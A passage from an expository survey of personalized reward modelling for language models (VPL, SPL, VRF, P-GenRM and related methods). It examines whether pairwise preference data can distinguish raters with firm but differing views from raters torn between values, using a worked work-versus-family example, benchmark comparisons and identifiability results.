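The first term rewards accurate prediction, so it is high when the encoder's values of z lead the decoder to expect the user's actual choice. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from the prior, p(z). The prior is the distribution the model assumes before seeing any of her choices, normally a standard normal distribution. If z is a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is zero when the encoder returns the prior unchanged, and about 2.3 when μ is 2 and σ is 0.5. The encoder therefore learns to move away from the prior only where doing so improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, which discourages overfitting to a handful of choices.

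Different values of z can produce scores on very different scales, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. In some experiments with simulated robots, Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the average probability that the option would beat the others, given z. This is an average Borda count, calculated for one user instead of the crowd.

The tests of VPL used simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users agree on the best and the worst of four animals but disagree about the two in between. On the pairs where the users disagree, a shared reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 63 percent of choices correctly, the 2023 method that predicts a distribution of scores reached 71 percent, and VPL reached 100 percent. A harder dataset, UF-P-2, uses answers that already had separate scores for several qualities. One simulated user always picks the more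 helpful answer and the other always picks the more honest one. VPL reached 75 percent, and a shared model reached 50 percent. With four users who each follow a different quality (UF-P-4), VPL reached 61 percent and the shared model 53 percent.

Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed or were indecisive, to focus on diverging preferences. Because of this filter, a shared model does no better than chance on UF-P-2. The filter also removed the cases that most resemble a user torn between values.

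### Why a wide distribution is expected to narrow

In VPL, a wide distribution that covers both a work-minded and a family-minded z represents uncertainty about the user, not a torn user. Suppose z is a single number, and in every dilemma between work and family the work answer's score exceeds the family answer's by 2z. Someone with z at 2 would choose work 98 percent of the time, and someone with z at −2 would choose it 2 percent of the time. For a new user, the model has only the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It predicts a 50 percent chance that she chooses work, because she could be either kind of person.

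Now suppose the daughter has judged eight such dilemmas and chosen work in four of them. An exact calculation by Bayes' rule keeps the mean of her distribution at 0 but reduces its standard deviation to about 0.35. After 24 dilemmas, again evenly split, the standard deviation is about 0.2. A user who chose work all eight times would have a mean of about 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The daughter's distribution is narrower because her even split rules out a strong taste in either direction, while eight choices of work show that the user prefers work but not how strongly.

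The width of the distribution thus measures uncertainty about z, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, even for someone who remains torn. If the daughter still cannot rank work and family after a hundred dilemmas, the model will have a precise estimate of z near 0 and will give the two answers nearly equal scores. It would reach the same estimate for someone who found all the questions trivial and picked at random.

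To reduce uncertainty about z, Poddar and colleagues propose asking the questions whose answers would give the most information about it, so that the model learns a user's tastes from fewer questions. In a simulated robot task, this method matched the performance of ordinary questioning with half as many queries. It suits a user with a definite taste that the model has not yet learned. More questions would not settle the daughter's conflict, and would only confirm that her z lies in the middle.

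Poddar and colleagues come closest to allowing for lasting uncertainty at the end of their paper, where they suggest that a system could stop or refuse to answer when it cannot reduce its uncertainty about a user's preferences. This would be a safety measure, because conflicting rewards can make a model vulnerable to jailbreaks. The rule would not detect the daughter's conflict, because the uncertainty about her z does shrink.

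A trained encoder only approximates the exact calculation, so experiments are partly needed to show how it handles mixed choices. Poddar and colleagues reversed some of their simulated users' past choices and checked how well VPL still predicted new ones. It still beat earlier methods with a quarter of the choices reversed, but with half reversed it did no better than a shared reward model, because the choices then carried no information about the user. A torn user's record could resemble those half-reversed choices. If so, her reward model would give the scores that suit the average user, and it would favour staying with the father if most people lean that way.

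### Registering which answer the user chose

VPL can also fail for users with clear tastes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that its encoder often returns almost the same distribution for everybody, a failure called posterior collapse. They suggest this happens because human feedback is noisy and hard to compress into a short vector, and because the decoder receives the whole question and answer, so it can predict many choices without z. Once the decoder stops using z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning the prior, and the model becomes a shared reward model. On UF-P-4, the collapse happened at every penalty strength they tried.

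One way to detect a collapsed encoder is to invent an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. A collapsed encoder gave the user and her opposite the same distribution over z. In a run that worked, the two distributions had the same variance, but their means had opposite signs. Kim and Kim made this mirror pattern a training goal in swap-guided preference learning (SPL), which adds a loss that pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the two variances alike. SPL also lets z follow more complicated distributions than the normal, while keeping the signals that change under swapping separate from those that do not. Its decoder can raise or lower the influence of z on the score.

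With a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, SPL correctly predicted 62.2 percent of choices on UF-P-4, against 57.1 percent for VPL and 57.4 percent for a shared model. On UF-P-2, SPL reached 63.7 percent, against 62.7 percent for VPL and 62.6 percent for the shared model. VPL's latent variable z had not collapsed on UF-P-2, yet VPL did about as well as the shared model, so avoiding collapse is not enough to make z useful.

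Suppose the daughter is torn, and has judged the same pairs several times and chosen each answer equally often. Swapping all her choices would leave her record unchanged, so under the mirror pattern the mean of her distribution would have to be zero, the only value equal to its own negative. Kim and Kim designed their decoder to reduce the influence of z when the signal about a user's preferences is uncertain. The daughter's scores would then move towards those of an average user, as they would if she had made hardly any choices.

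Other personalized models have no encoder and instead place a user's past comparisons in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by reversing the labels that marked which answers the user had chosen. Although the reversed record describes a person with the opposite tastes, the models on average kept 86 percent of the predictions they had originally got right. The models did use the past comparisons, since adding them raised one model's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48 to 97 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied more on shortcuts, such as the topics of a user's earlier questions, than on the user's preferences between answers.

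Their remedy, preference-aligned test-time training, stores the choices in the weights of the network. It changes one weight matrix in selected layers for each user, without the expensive backpropagation that ordinary training needs:

W(user) = W(shared) + η × v × (sum over comparisons of k(chosen) − k(rejected))ᵀ.

Here k is a vector that summarizes a question and a whole answer, v is a fixed direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. Each comparison adds a correction that raises the scores of answers like the chosen one and lowers those of answers like the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with one such layer, reversing all the labels exactly reverses the change in the score difference between any two answers. In their experiments, reversing the labels changed 78 percent of the initially correct predictions, up from 14 percent.

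With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, their method reached 75.4 percent on UF-P-2, 64.0 percent on UF-P-4 and 61.3 percent on PersonalLLM, a benchmark that simulates users by combining existing reward models in different ways. The best of the eight rival methods on each dataset reached 69.6, 60.5 and 58.2 percent.

Under the formula for the weights, a torn user's opposite choices on the same pair cancel. If the daughter chose the work answer once and the family answer once, the two corrections would add up to zero and leave her with the shared weights, like a user who had never made a comparison. Ten choices for work and eight for family would have the same effect as two for work and none for family. On different dilemmas the cancellation would only be approximate, but the method does not record how many choices it has added together, so it cannot distinguish a user who made many conflicting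 choices from one who made few choices.

### Users as weights over shared tastes

A user with few past choices gives a model little to learn from. In the PRISM dataset, users have fewer than six conversations with language models on average. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, address this by having all users share a small set of reward functions, each meant to represent one style of preference. Only the weights differ between users:

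r(user, answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(answer),

where φ₁ to φ_K are the shared functions and the weights add up to 1. In their method, variational reward factorization or VRF, both the user and each shared style have a normal distribution in the same space, and the user's weight on a style is larger the closer the two distributions are.

Each past comparison gives the encoder a normal distribution of its own, and VRF multiplies these together to obtain the user's distribution. Its variance is then

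σ(user)² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_M²),

where M is the number of comparisons. If every comparison has a standard deviation of 1, four comparisons give the user a standard deviation of 0.5, and sixteen give 0.25. The means of the separate distributions don't appear in the formula. Sixteen choices that point in opposite directions therefore narrow the user's distribution as much as sixteen that agree, provided that the encoder gives each choice the same variance.

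Lee and colleagues nevertheless want the width to reflect both a lack of data and a variety of tastes. They argue that an estimate should be less certain for a user who likes several styles than for one who sticks to a single style. Among the PRISM users they describe, one with three comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.75. Another, with ten comparisons spread over five styles, had 0.56, and a third, with ten concentrated on two styles, had a lower value. The difference between the last two must come from the variances that the encoder gave to individual comparisons. Even so, thirty more comparisons of the same kind would reduce the varied user's standard deviation to 0.28, well below the 0.75 of the consistent user with three. A single number cannot represent both a lack of data, which more comparisons would fix, and a variety of tastes, which would remain.

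VRF has another measure of spread that comes closer to conflict within a person. For any two answers, the method calculates how much the shared reward functions disagree, as a variance that uses the user's weights. Suppose one function puts the job answer 2 points ahead, another puts the father answer 2 points ahead, and the daughter has a weight of 0.5 on each. Her total difference is 0, and the variance is 4. For two answers that differ only by a comma, both functions would give a difference of about 0, so the variance would also be about 0. VRF can therefore distinguish a pair that divides the daughter's tastes from one to which she is indifferent, which a single score cannot do.

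It does not use the variance for that purpose. Lee and colleagues interpret the variance as uncertainty in the reward estimate. During training, they divide the predicted score difference by √(1 + πσ²/8), which moves the predicted probability towards 50 percent. The final reward is still just the weighted sum. If a small raise added 0.2 points to the job's lead on the work-minded function, the job answer would be 0.1 points ahead, and the model would in effect settle the daughter's question for her.

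VRF improved predictions on all three benchmarks. On PersonalLLM, which has the most varied users, its accuracy was 95.3 percent, against 90.4 percent for a shared reward model and 86.6 percent for VPL. On PRISM, VRF reached 61.8 percent, the shared model 60.1 percent and VPL 59.2 percent. On TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries, the results in the same order were 62.9, 60.9 and 57.7 percent in the version with more training data per user. VRF's probabilities were also more reliable, and on PRISM the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.027, against 0.084 for the shared model.

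### A different taste in each context

Some apparent conflicts within a person come from combining her choices from different situations. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A model that pools all her comparisons would place her halfway between the two, although she has a clear preference in each setting.

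P-GenRM is a language model that writes out its evaluation instead of computing a score directly. Given a user's question and some of her history, it writes a short description of the user in that situation, then a list of weighted criteria, and then a score for each candidate answer. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on written evaluations from a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for scoring the user's preferred answer higher and a smaller reward for covering her stated preferences. Finally, they trained it on increasingly difficult pairs.

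PersonalRewardBench consists of hard and highly personal cases from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The version of P-GenRM built on Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted 72.7 percent of choices on the Chatbot Arena part and 65.3 percent on the PRISM part. A shared reward model reached 67.2 and 63.3 percent, and VPL about 58 percent on both.

Accuracy rose further, to 75.9 and 68.1 percent, when the model wrote sixteen evaluations based on the user's own history and eight based on the histories of similar users, then combined the two sets' average scores. The user's own history mattered most, since accuracy fell to 66.9 and 57.7 percent with only the eight evaluations based on similar users' histories.

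Separating contexts does not help the daughter if her question about the job raises both considerations at once. The sampled evaluations might then differ because some put more weight on ambition and others on family. Suppose eight of the sixteen give the job answer 8 points and the father answer 5, and the other eight do the reverse. Both answers average 6.5, as they would if all sixteen evaluations had given each answer 6.5. Zhang and colleagues average the evaluations to reduce noise in the inferred preferences, but this also removes any sign of a real conflict. The written description could state that a user cannot rank work and family, which a vector cannot express explicitly, but the method must still turn the description into one number for each answer.

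### What the accuracy figures measure

The reported accuracies depend heavily on how each team built its test. The table gives the percentage of choices that a shared reward model, VPL and each newer method predicted correctly.

| Test | Shared model | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues | 49.8 | 74.8 | – |
| UF-P-2, Kim and Kim | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UF-P-2, Wang and colleagues | 49.9 | 50.2 | 75.4 |
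| UF-P-4, Kim and Kim | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | 90.4 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| PersonalLLM, Wang and colleagues | 48.8 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.1 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| PRISM, Zhang and colleagues | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues | 67.2 | 58.1 | 72.7 |

In the table, VPL has a large advantage only in the original experiment. In the table's eight later tests, it scored below the shared model in five and at best little more than a point above it. It did much better on the simpler Pets dataset, where Kim and Kim found that it scored 99.7 percent against a shared model's 57.5 with Llama-3.2-3B, and 75.3 percent against 60.7 with Llama-3.1-8B. The teams that ran the later tests were all presenting rival methods and used different language models, so their tests do not prove that VPL cannot work, but they do show that its results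 are fragile. A benchmark's difficulty also depends on the setup. A shared model predicted 90 percent of choices in one version of PersonalLLM and did no better than chance in another.

The gains also tend to be smaller for real people than for simulated ones. On PRISM, the newer methods beat a shared model by about two points, while one of them beat it by more than twenty-five points on UF-P-2. This may be partly because simulated users are ideally suited to these methods. Each UF-P user follows a single criterion in every comparison, and each PersonalLLM user follows a fixed combination of reward models, so their choices are always consistent.

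Measuring a reward model's accuracy assumes that every recorded choice reveals a preference. Lee and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher than the rejected one. If the daughter picked between the job answer and the father answer only because the form required it, a model that scored them equally would be wrong whichever she picked, while a model that wrongly scored one well above the other would be right about half the time.

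## Why the same comparisons fit a divided crowd and a divided person

On a single pair of answers, raters who are sure but disagree can produce the same even split as raters who are each torn. The difference may not show in the totals even after many people have judged many pairs, as the daughter's example shows once the raters have exact weights.

### Two crowds with the same percentages

Suppose each rater adds up the earlier scores for work and family, giving work a weight of w. In the sure crowd, half the raters use w = 0.4 and the other half use w = 0.6. In the torn crowd, every rater finds both weights reasonable and picks one at random each time she has to choose.

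Staying wins at a weight of 0.4 and going wins at 0.6, so both crowds split 50/50. The small raise changes neither result, so the split stays the same. If the developer asks raters to compare the job with and without the raise, everyone in both crowds prefers the raise. If the work score rises to 11, everyone in both crowds chooses to go.

Comparing any other pair of options would not distinguish the two crowds either. An option's share of the votes is the share of judgments made with a weight that favours it, and in both crowds each weight accounts for half the judgments. An ensemble of two reward functions, one for each weight, would therefore be perfectly pairwise calibrated for either crowd.

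The small-improvement test still rules out a crowd of indifferent raters when applied to totals, because all of them would switch to going once the firm added the raise. It cannot distinguish a crowd of sure raters from a crowd of torn ones, because a small raise would not change either group's choices.

Asking the same people again separates the two crowds. Raters in the sure crowd repeat all their answers. A rater in the torn crowd has an even chance of adopting the same weight as before, so half of the answers change. Asking one rater to compare three different pairs can also reveal the difference. At a weight of 0.4 the ranking is staying, holding the job for a year, going, and at 0.6 it is the reverse. A sure rater's three judgments always fit one of these rankings. A torn rater who chooses a weight afresh for each pair gives circular answers a quarter of the time, for example by choosing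 going over staying, staying over holding the job, and holding the job over going. These circles can't be detected in anonymous data, because nobody can tell which three judgments came from one person.

Both tests assume that a torn rater chooses afresh each time. She may instead remember her first answer and want to seem consistent, or she may have committed herself to it, as Chang thinks people do when options are on a par. If every torn rater keeps her first pick, the torn crowd repeats all its answers and looks the same as a divided crowd whose members are sure. If 60 percent of a torn crowd keep their first pick and the rest choose afresh, 20 percent of the answers change on repetition, as they would in a crowd where 60 percent were sure and only 40 percent were torn.

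Real raters probably differ by degrees in how consistent they are, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency on related questions varied continuously across raters rather than splitting them into good and bad ones.

A developer could try to identify loyal but torn raters by raising and lowering the offer in small steps. A rater with a weight of 0.4 switches to going when the work score for going passes 10, and a rater with a weight of 0.6 switches at about 6.7. A sure rater switches at the same point whether the offer is rising or falling. A torn rater who keeps her last pick until the other option is clearly better would switch to going at 10 as the offer rises, and back to staying at 6.7 as it falls. The gap between the two points would measure how far her values leave the choice open. But a sure rater who simply dislikes changing her answer would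 also show a gap.

### What repeats and a "cannot say" option identify

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, put the problem in general terms. In their model, a rater's real response to a pair is +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, or 0 for anything else, including a tie, a refusal or a judgment that the two are incomparable. A form that offers only two choices turns each 0 into the toss of a fair coin. Three numbers describe the responses to a pair:

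- μ is the average response, from −1 to +1.
- τ measures lasting disagreement. If each rater answered the question many times, she would have her own average response, and τ is the variance of those averages across raters.
- α is the share of responses that are really 0.

Only μ can be learned from anonymous forced choices, because the first answer's share of the vote is (1 + μ)/2 whatever τ and α are. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ and α can then take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For an even split, μ is 0, so τ and α can be any nonnegative numbers whose sum is at most 1. The sure crowd is the extreme case where τ = 1 and α = 0. If both are 0, every rater gives a definite answer that varies at random. If α = 1, every rater would have said that she could not choose.

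The torn crowd could be at either of the last two corners, depending on whether the raters temporarily adopt a weight or only pick an answer because the form requires one.

A clear majority is ambiguous as well. If 70 percent choose the job answer, μ is 0.4, so α can be as high as 0.6. For example, 40 raters in a hundred might favour the job while the other 60 cannot say and toss a coin, which would add 30 votes to each side.

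To find τ, a developer can put the same question to the same raters twice. Let D(different) be the chance that two raters disagree, and D(same) the chance that one rater contradicts herself. Then

D(different) − D(same) = τ/2.

The difference is 0.5 − 0 for the sure crowd, so τ is 1, and 0.5 − 0.5 for the torn crowd, so τ is 0. The formula holds if a rater's two answers are independent given her stable tendencies, an assumption that fails when she remembers her first answer. In the crowd where 60 percent keep their first pick, the formula gives a τ of 0.6, although every rater is torn.

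To find α, the developer can add a third option to the form and count how many raters choose it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats cannot reveal α and that a third option cannot reveal τ, so a developer who wants both needs both kinds of data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports a similar conclusion from Chidambaram and colleagues' work on training language models directly from comparisons. It describes how two-way labels can mix the signals of unobserved groups so that they can't be separated without further structure, which is a reason to offer raters a third response.

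The distinction changes what a developer should do. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a decision rule in which a developer asks a follow-up question or abstains if α is high, personalizes the model if τ is high, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise and averages it away. If two crowds make the same forced choices but call for different actions, any test based on those choices has a worst-case error rate of at least one half. The rule can also mislead a developer who collects repeated answers but offers no third option, because the torn crowd then shows no lasting disagreement and its conflict looks like noise.

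Estimating these numbers for a single question takes a lot of data. In the simulations, the true values were at least 0.13 from the decision rule's thresholds. At that distance, the theorem requires about 9,000 repeated pairs, 36,000 ordinary labels and 570 labels with a third option to guarantee the right action for one question with 95 percent confidence. Such guarantees are usually pessimistic, and in the simulations 512 ordinary labels combined with at most 64 of each other kind reliably led to the right action. But the simulated data came from the model itself, and datasets such as MultiPref have only four raters per pair. In practice, a developer would have to pool many similar questions and assume that raters respond to them in similar ways.

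### Recovering the rankings behind the votes

A more ambitious approach is to work backwards from the vote shares to the rankings that produced them, but this fails without further assumptions. If half the sure crowd ranks staying first, then holding the job, then going, and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits 50/50. An equal mix of any other ranking and its reverse gives the same result. Five answers have 120 possible rankings, whose shares must add up to 100%, so there are 119 unknown shares and only 10 pairs to measure.

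Comparisons can reveal more about the components if each has a simple form. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a population with two types of user, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They proved that the percentages for all pairs among five or more items almost always determine both sets of scores and the share of each type. Only differences in score affect the percentages, so each type has one free score fewer than the number of items. Four items are too few because they give seven unknowns, including the share, but only six pairs, whereas five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

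Enough equations do not guarantee a single solution. The proof turns the percentages into polynomial equations and uses a computer to check that one case has exactly two solutions, which are the same mixture with the labels of the two types swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends the result to nearly all other cases. Each further item adds equations that determine its scores.

"Almost always" excludes a set of exceptions with zero volume in the space of possible scores. One exception is a crowd split equally between two types with exactly opposite scores, so that one type's r is the other's −r. The two types' probabilities for any comparison then average to 50 percent, as they would for any other two opposite types of equal size or for a population with no preferences. A crowd close to this exception is identifiable in theory, but its percentages are all close to 50, so a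 developer would need very many comparisons to distinguish it from an indifferent one. The theorem covers only two types, assumes exact percentages, and does not give the number of comparisons needed.

Rankings of several items carry more information than separate comparisons, because one ranking links several judgments by the same person. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used them to teach robots from people with different preferences, for example about which of three shelves a banana belongs on. They model a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks a favourite, with higher-scoring items more likely, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Building on earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, they show that rankings of K items almost always identify a mixture of M reward functions if

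M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!,

where the half brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six items are enough for two reward functions and eight for six.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For four items, the formula gives M = 1, yet Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that rankings of four items almost always identify a mixture of two such models. Their theorem allows for exceptions and covers only mixtures of two, so it is consistent with Myers and colleagues' warning that pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal the components of a mixture.

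Even if a method recovered the reward functions perfectly, it would not show whether each one belonged to some of the people or to everyone some of the time. Suppose a torn rater adopts one weight and keeps it until she has ranked all the answers. The torn crowd and the sure crowd then produce the same rankings in the same proportions, and Myers and colleagues' method would correctly find two reward functions with equal shares in both. Myers and colleagues call each reward function an "expert", but they do not assume that an expert is one person. They advise against grouping data by person, partly because a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

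### What it takes to learn even the average

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover even the average of all raters' scores, which a developer might want without asking who holds which view. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the finding in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide people into types with different reward functions, and prove the result for any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the scores. They aim for the average because, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum ranks the answers the same way whatever constant is added to each type's scores, which excludes the max-min rule.

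One of their proofs uses a crowd of mostly indifferent people. Suppose the job answer leads by one point on average. If it leads by one point for everybody, 73 percent choose it. If it leads by a hundred points for one rater in a hundred and the rest are indifferent, 50.5 percent choose it. If it leads by ten thousand points for one rater in ten thousand, 50.005 percent do. The average lead is the same each time, but the split gets closer to even as fewer people hold the preference, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough to detect it in every such crowd.

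Comparisons can also fail to reveal the average lead when raters form two equal groups. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer one answer to each of its rivals, which are all equally good. The shares in the two groups could be 77 and 57 percent, giving an average lead of 0.73, or 97 and 37 percent, giving an average lead of 1.41. The ties among the rivals make this case an exception to the 2022 theorem about two Bradley–Terry types.

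The minimum information that helps is knowing that two answers came from the same rater. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much the types vary, then use the estimate to correct Direct Preference Optimization. Raters don't need to see a question twice, because a model trained on the linked answers predicts the chance that one person would choose the same answer both times. In the sure crowd, the chance that a random rater would choose going both times is 0.5. Subtracting 0.25, the square of the overall share, leaves a variance of 0.25. In the torn crowd, the chance is 0.25 and the variance is zero, so the correction has no effect. The correction is approximate because it drops the smaller terms of a series.

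Calculating the average lead exactly requires more information, because one person of every type must judge each pair. If preferences within each type follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then when all types agree, the chance that they agree on A is the sigmoid of the sum of A's leads. For example, if A leads by 2 points for one type and trails by 1 point for another, the two agree on A with a probability of about 0.237 and on B with a probability of about 0.087. A's share of the agreements is therefore about 73 percent, which is the sigmoid of 1. The leads sum to 1 point across the two types, so the average lead is 0.5 points.

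Training only on the agreements therefore gives the right average. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that learns the right average must ignore every case where the types disagree. The method would learn nothing from a question like the daughter's, where committed groups never agree.

The researchers tested the method with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6 percent of test pairs in the order of the true average, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on agreements. For language models trained directly on the comparisons, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical, though this requires knowing the types.

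### Spread, attention and habit

Reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation for each answer are meant to show which answers divide raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons do not uniquely determine these numbers. Adding a constant to every mean, as with single scores, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the predicted percentages unchanged. Because raters compare only answers to the same question, this multiplier could differ from one question to the next. A developer who sees a standard deviation of 2 for the job answer and 0.5 for a restaurant tip can't conclude from comparisons that the job answer is more divisive.

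Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each answer on its own: whether its value exceeds a low threshold, and whether it exceeds a high one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each share corresponds to a number of standard deviations, z₁ for the low threshold t₁ and z₂ for the high threshold t₂. The spread and the mean are then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69 percent of judgments put the job answer above 0 and 31 percent put it above 1, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is about 1. If 98 percent put a restaurant tip above 0 and 2 percent put it above 1, its mean is also 0.5, but its spread is only about 0.24. If the father answer had the same percentages as the job answer, and a second, similar tip had the same percentages as the first, comparisons within each pair would split 50/50, and the thresholds would show that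 only the job and father answers are contentious. But they would not show whether 69 percent of people always put the job answer above 0 or everyone does so 69 percent of the time.

The method also needs raters who understand the thresholds in the same way. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that, in a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent. People who use a scale this differently can appear to disagree about an answer they value equally. To avoid the cost of new human ratings, Fang and colleagues derived the threshold labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the spreads in their experiments do not come directly from people's ratings of each answer.

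An even split may also mean that raters missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of choosing one answer over another as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the score difference that a careful reader would find, β is the attention raters pay, and η is a default, such as a habit of preferring longer answers. Suppose the job answer contains a false claim about visas, and a careful reader would put the father answer 2 points ahead. With β at 1 and no default, 88 percent choose the father answer. If raters skim and β falls to 0, the vote is 50/50. It is also 50/50 if they read carefully but have a default worth 2 points in favour of the job answer. Xing proves that for any scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed percentages exactly. Larger datasets of the same kind and more flexible models therefore cannot solve the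 problem.

Careless raters can easily be mistaken for torn ones because they answer at random when the developer repeats a question, and a small raise may not change their votes if they don't notice it. Comparing the job with the raise directly to the job without it helps, because a torn rater always chooses the raise and a rater who does not read it splits evenly. Response times may help too. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, while the choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. That task had a correct answer, so it is uncertain how response times would behave when somebody is torn between work and family.

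Anonymous votes can at least show that a single score is inadequate. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena and found more circular patterns than chance would produce if each model had one true score (p = 0.008). Uneven attention, differences between raters, or differences between prompts could explain the excess.

### What each kind of data can separate

Developers have to combine several kinds of data to tell sure, torn, indifferent and careless raters apart. A "cannot rank" option seems the most direct, but Saravanan and colleagues' third response also covers ties and refusals, so the form would need to list these separately or include a small-improvement test. Some raters also avoid such options. In the study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters marked from zero to 26 percent of their comparisons as ties.

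| Data the developer collects | What they can separate | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identity, which links one person's answers to different questions | People who lean the same way on every work–family question from people whose leaning varies | Whether the variation comes from being torn, from carelessness or from relevant differences between the questions |
| Repeated items | Lasting disagreement between people from answers that change each time | Torn raters who keep their first pick look sure, and careless raters look torn |
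| Small improvements | Indifferent raters, who all switch to the improved option, from sure and torn raters, who do not | Sure raters from torn ones, unless the developer also moves the offer up and down for the same person |
| A "cannot rank" option | Raters with a definite preference from raters without one | Torn raters from indifferent ones if the option includes ties, and torn raters who pick an answer anyway |
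| Ratings against a fixed standard | Two answers that everyone finds middling from two that get both high and low ratings | Whether the spread lies between people or within each of them, and whether raters use the scale in the same way |

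## What is known about individual raters

Most preference datasets record a rater's verdict on a pair of answers only once, so they cannot show whether she would give it again. In a few recent studies, researchers asked the same people again or found near-identical questions in existing data. Economists have a longer record of experiments on people who cannot rank two options. In both kinds of study, a person who contradicts herself may be torn between values, but she may also have been careless, had no opinion, or reacted to a change in wording.

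### Asking the same question again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about the participant. They used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times for 51 pairs, or 68 percent.

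The 68 percent repeat rate lies between the 100 percent expected of sure raters and the 50 percent expected of torn raters who choose afresh each time. If we ignore moves to "about the same", a group would reach 68 percent if 36 percent of its judgments were fixed and the rest were coin tosses, or if every rater picked their favoured answer four times in five. The study does not report how many of the 24 changes were reversals and how many were moves to "about the same", which is a much smaller change of mind.

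Participants who had called one answer much better repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), and those who had called it slightly better did so in 17 of 29 (59 percent). With so few cases the gap could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. People who see strong reasons for both answers may also tick "slightly better", and the filter would remove their judgments along with those of people who did not care. The filter therefore makes sense only if slight preferences are noise.

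People are also inconsistent when they judge matters of fact about two answers. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, with 5 as the highest score, and judged some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19. Repeating an exact score is harder than preferring the same answer twice, so these raters seem to have been more consistent than the ten in the memory study. Preferences may be less stable than perceptions, but the samples are too small and too different to establish this.

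Even a much larger version of the memory study could not show how much of the disagreement between raters persists over time, because each participant judged answers to her own questions. The formula of Saravanan and colleagues requires different people to judge the same pair of answers.

### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for inconsistent ratings by the same person. In PRISM, people score language models' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, a hundred people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, and matched two prompts from the same rater if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a matched pair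 inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' scores.

By this criterion, 136 of 683 matched pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical rater is routinely inconsistent.

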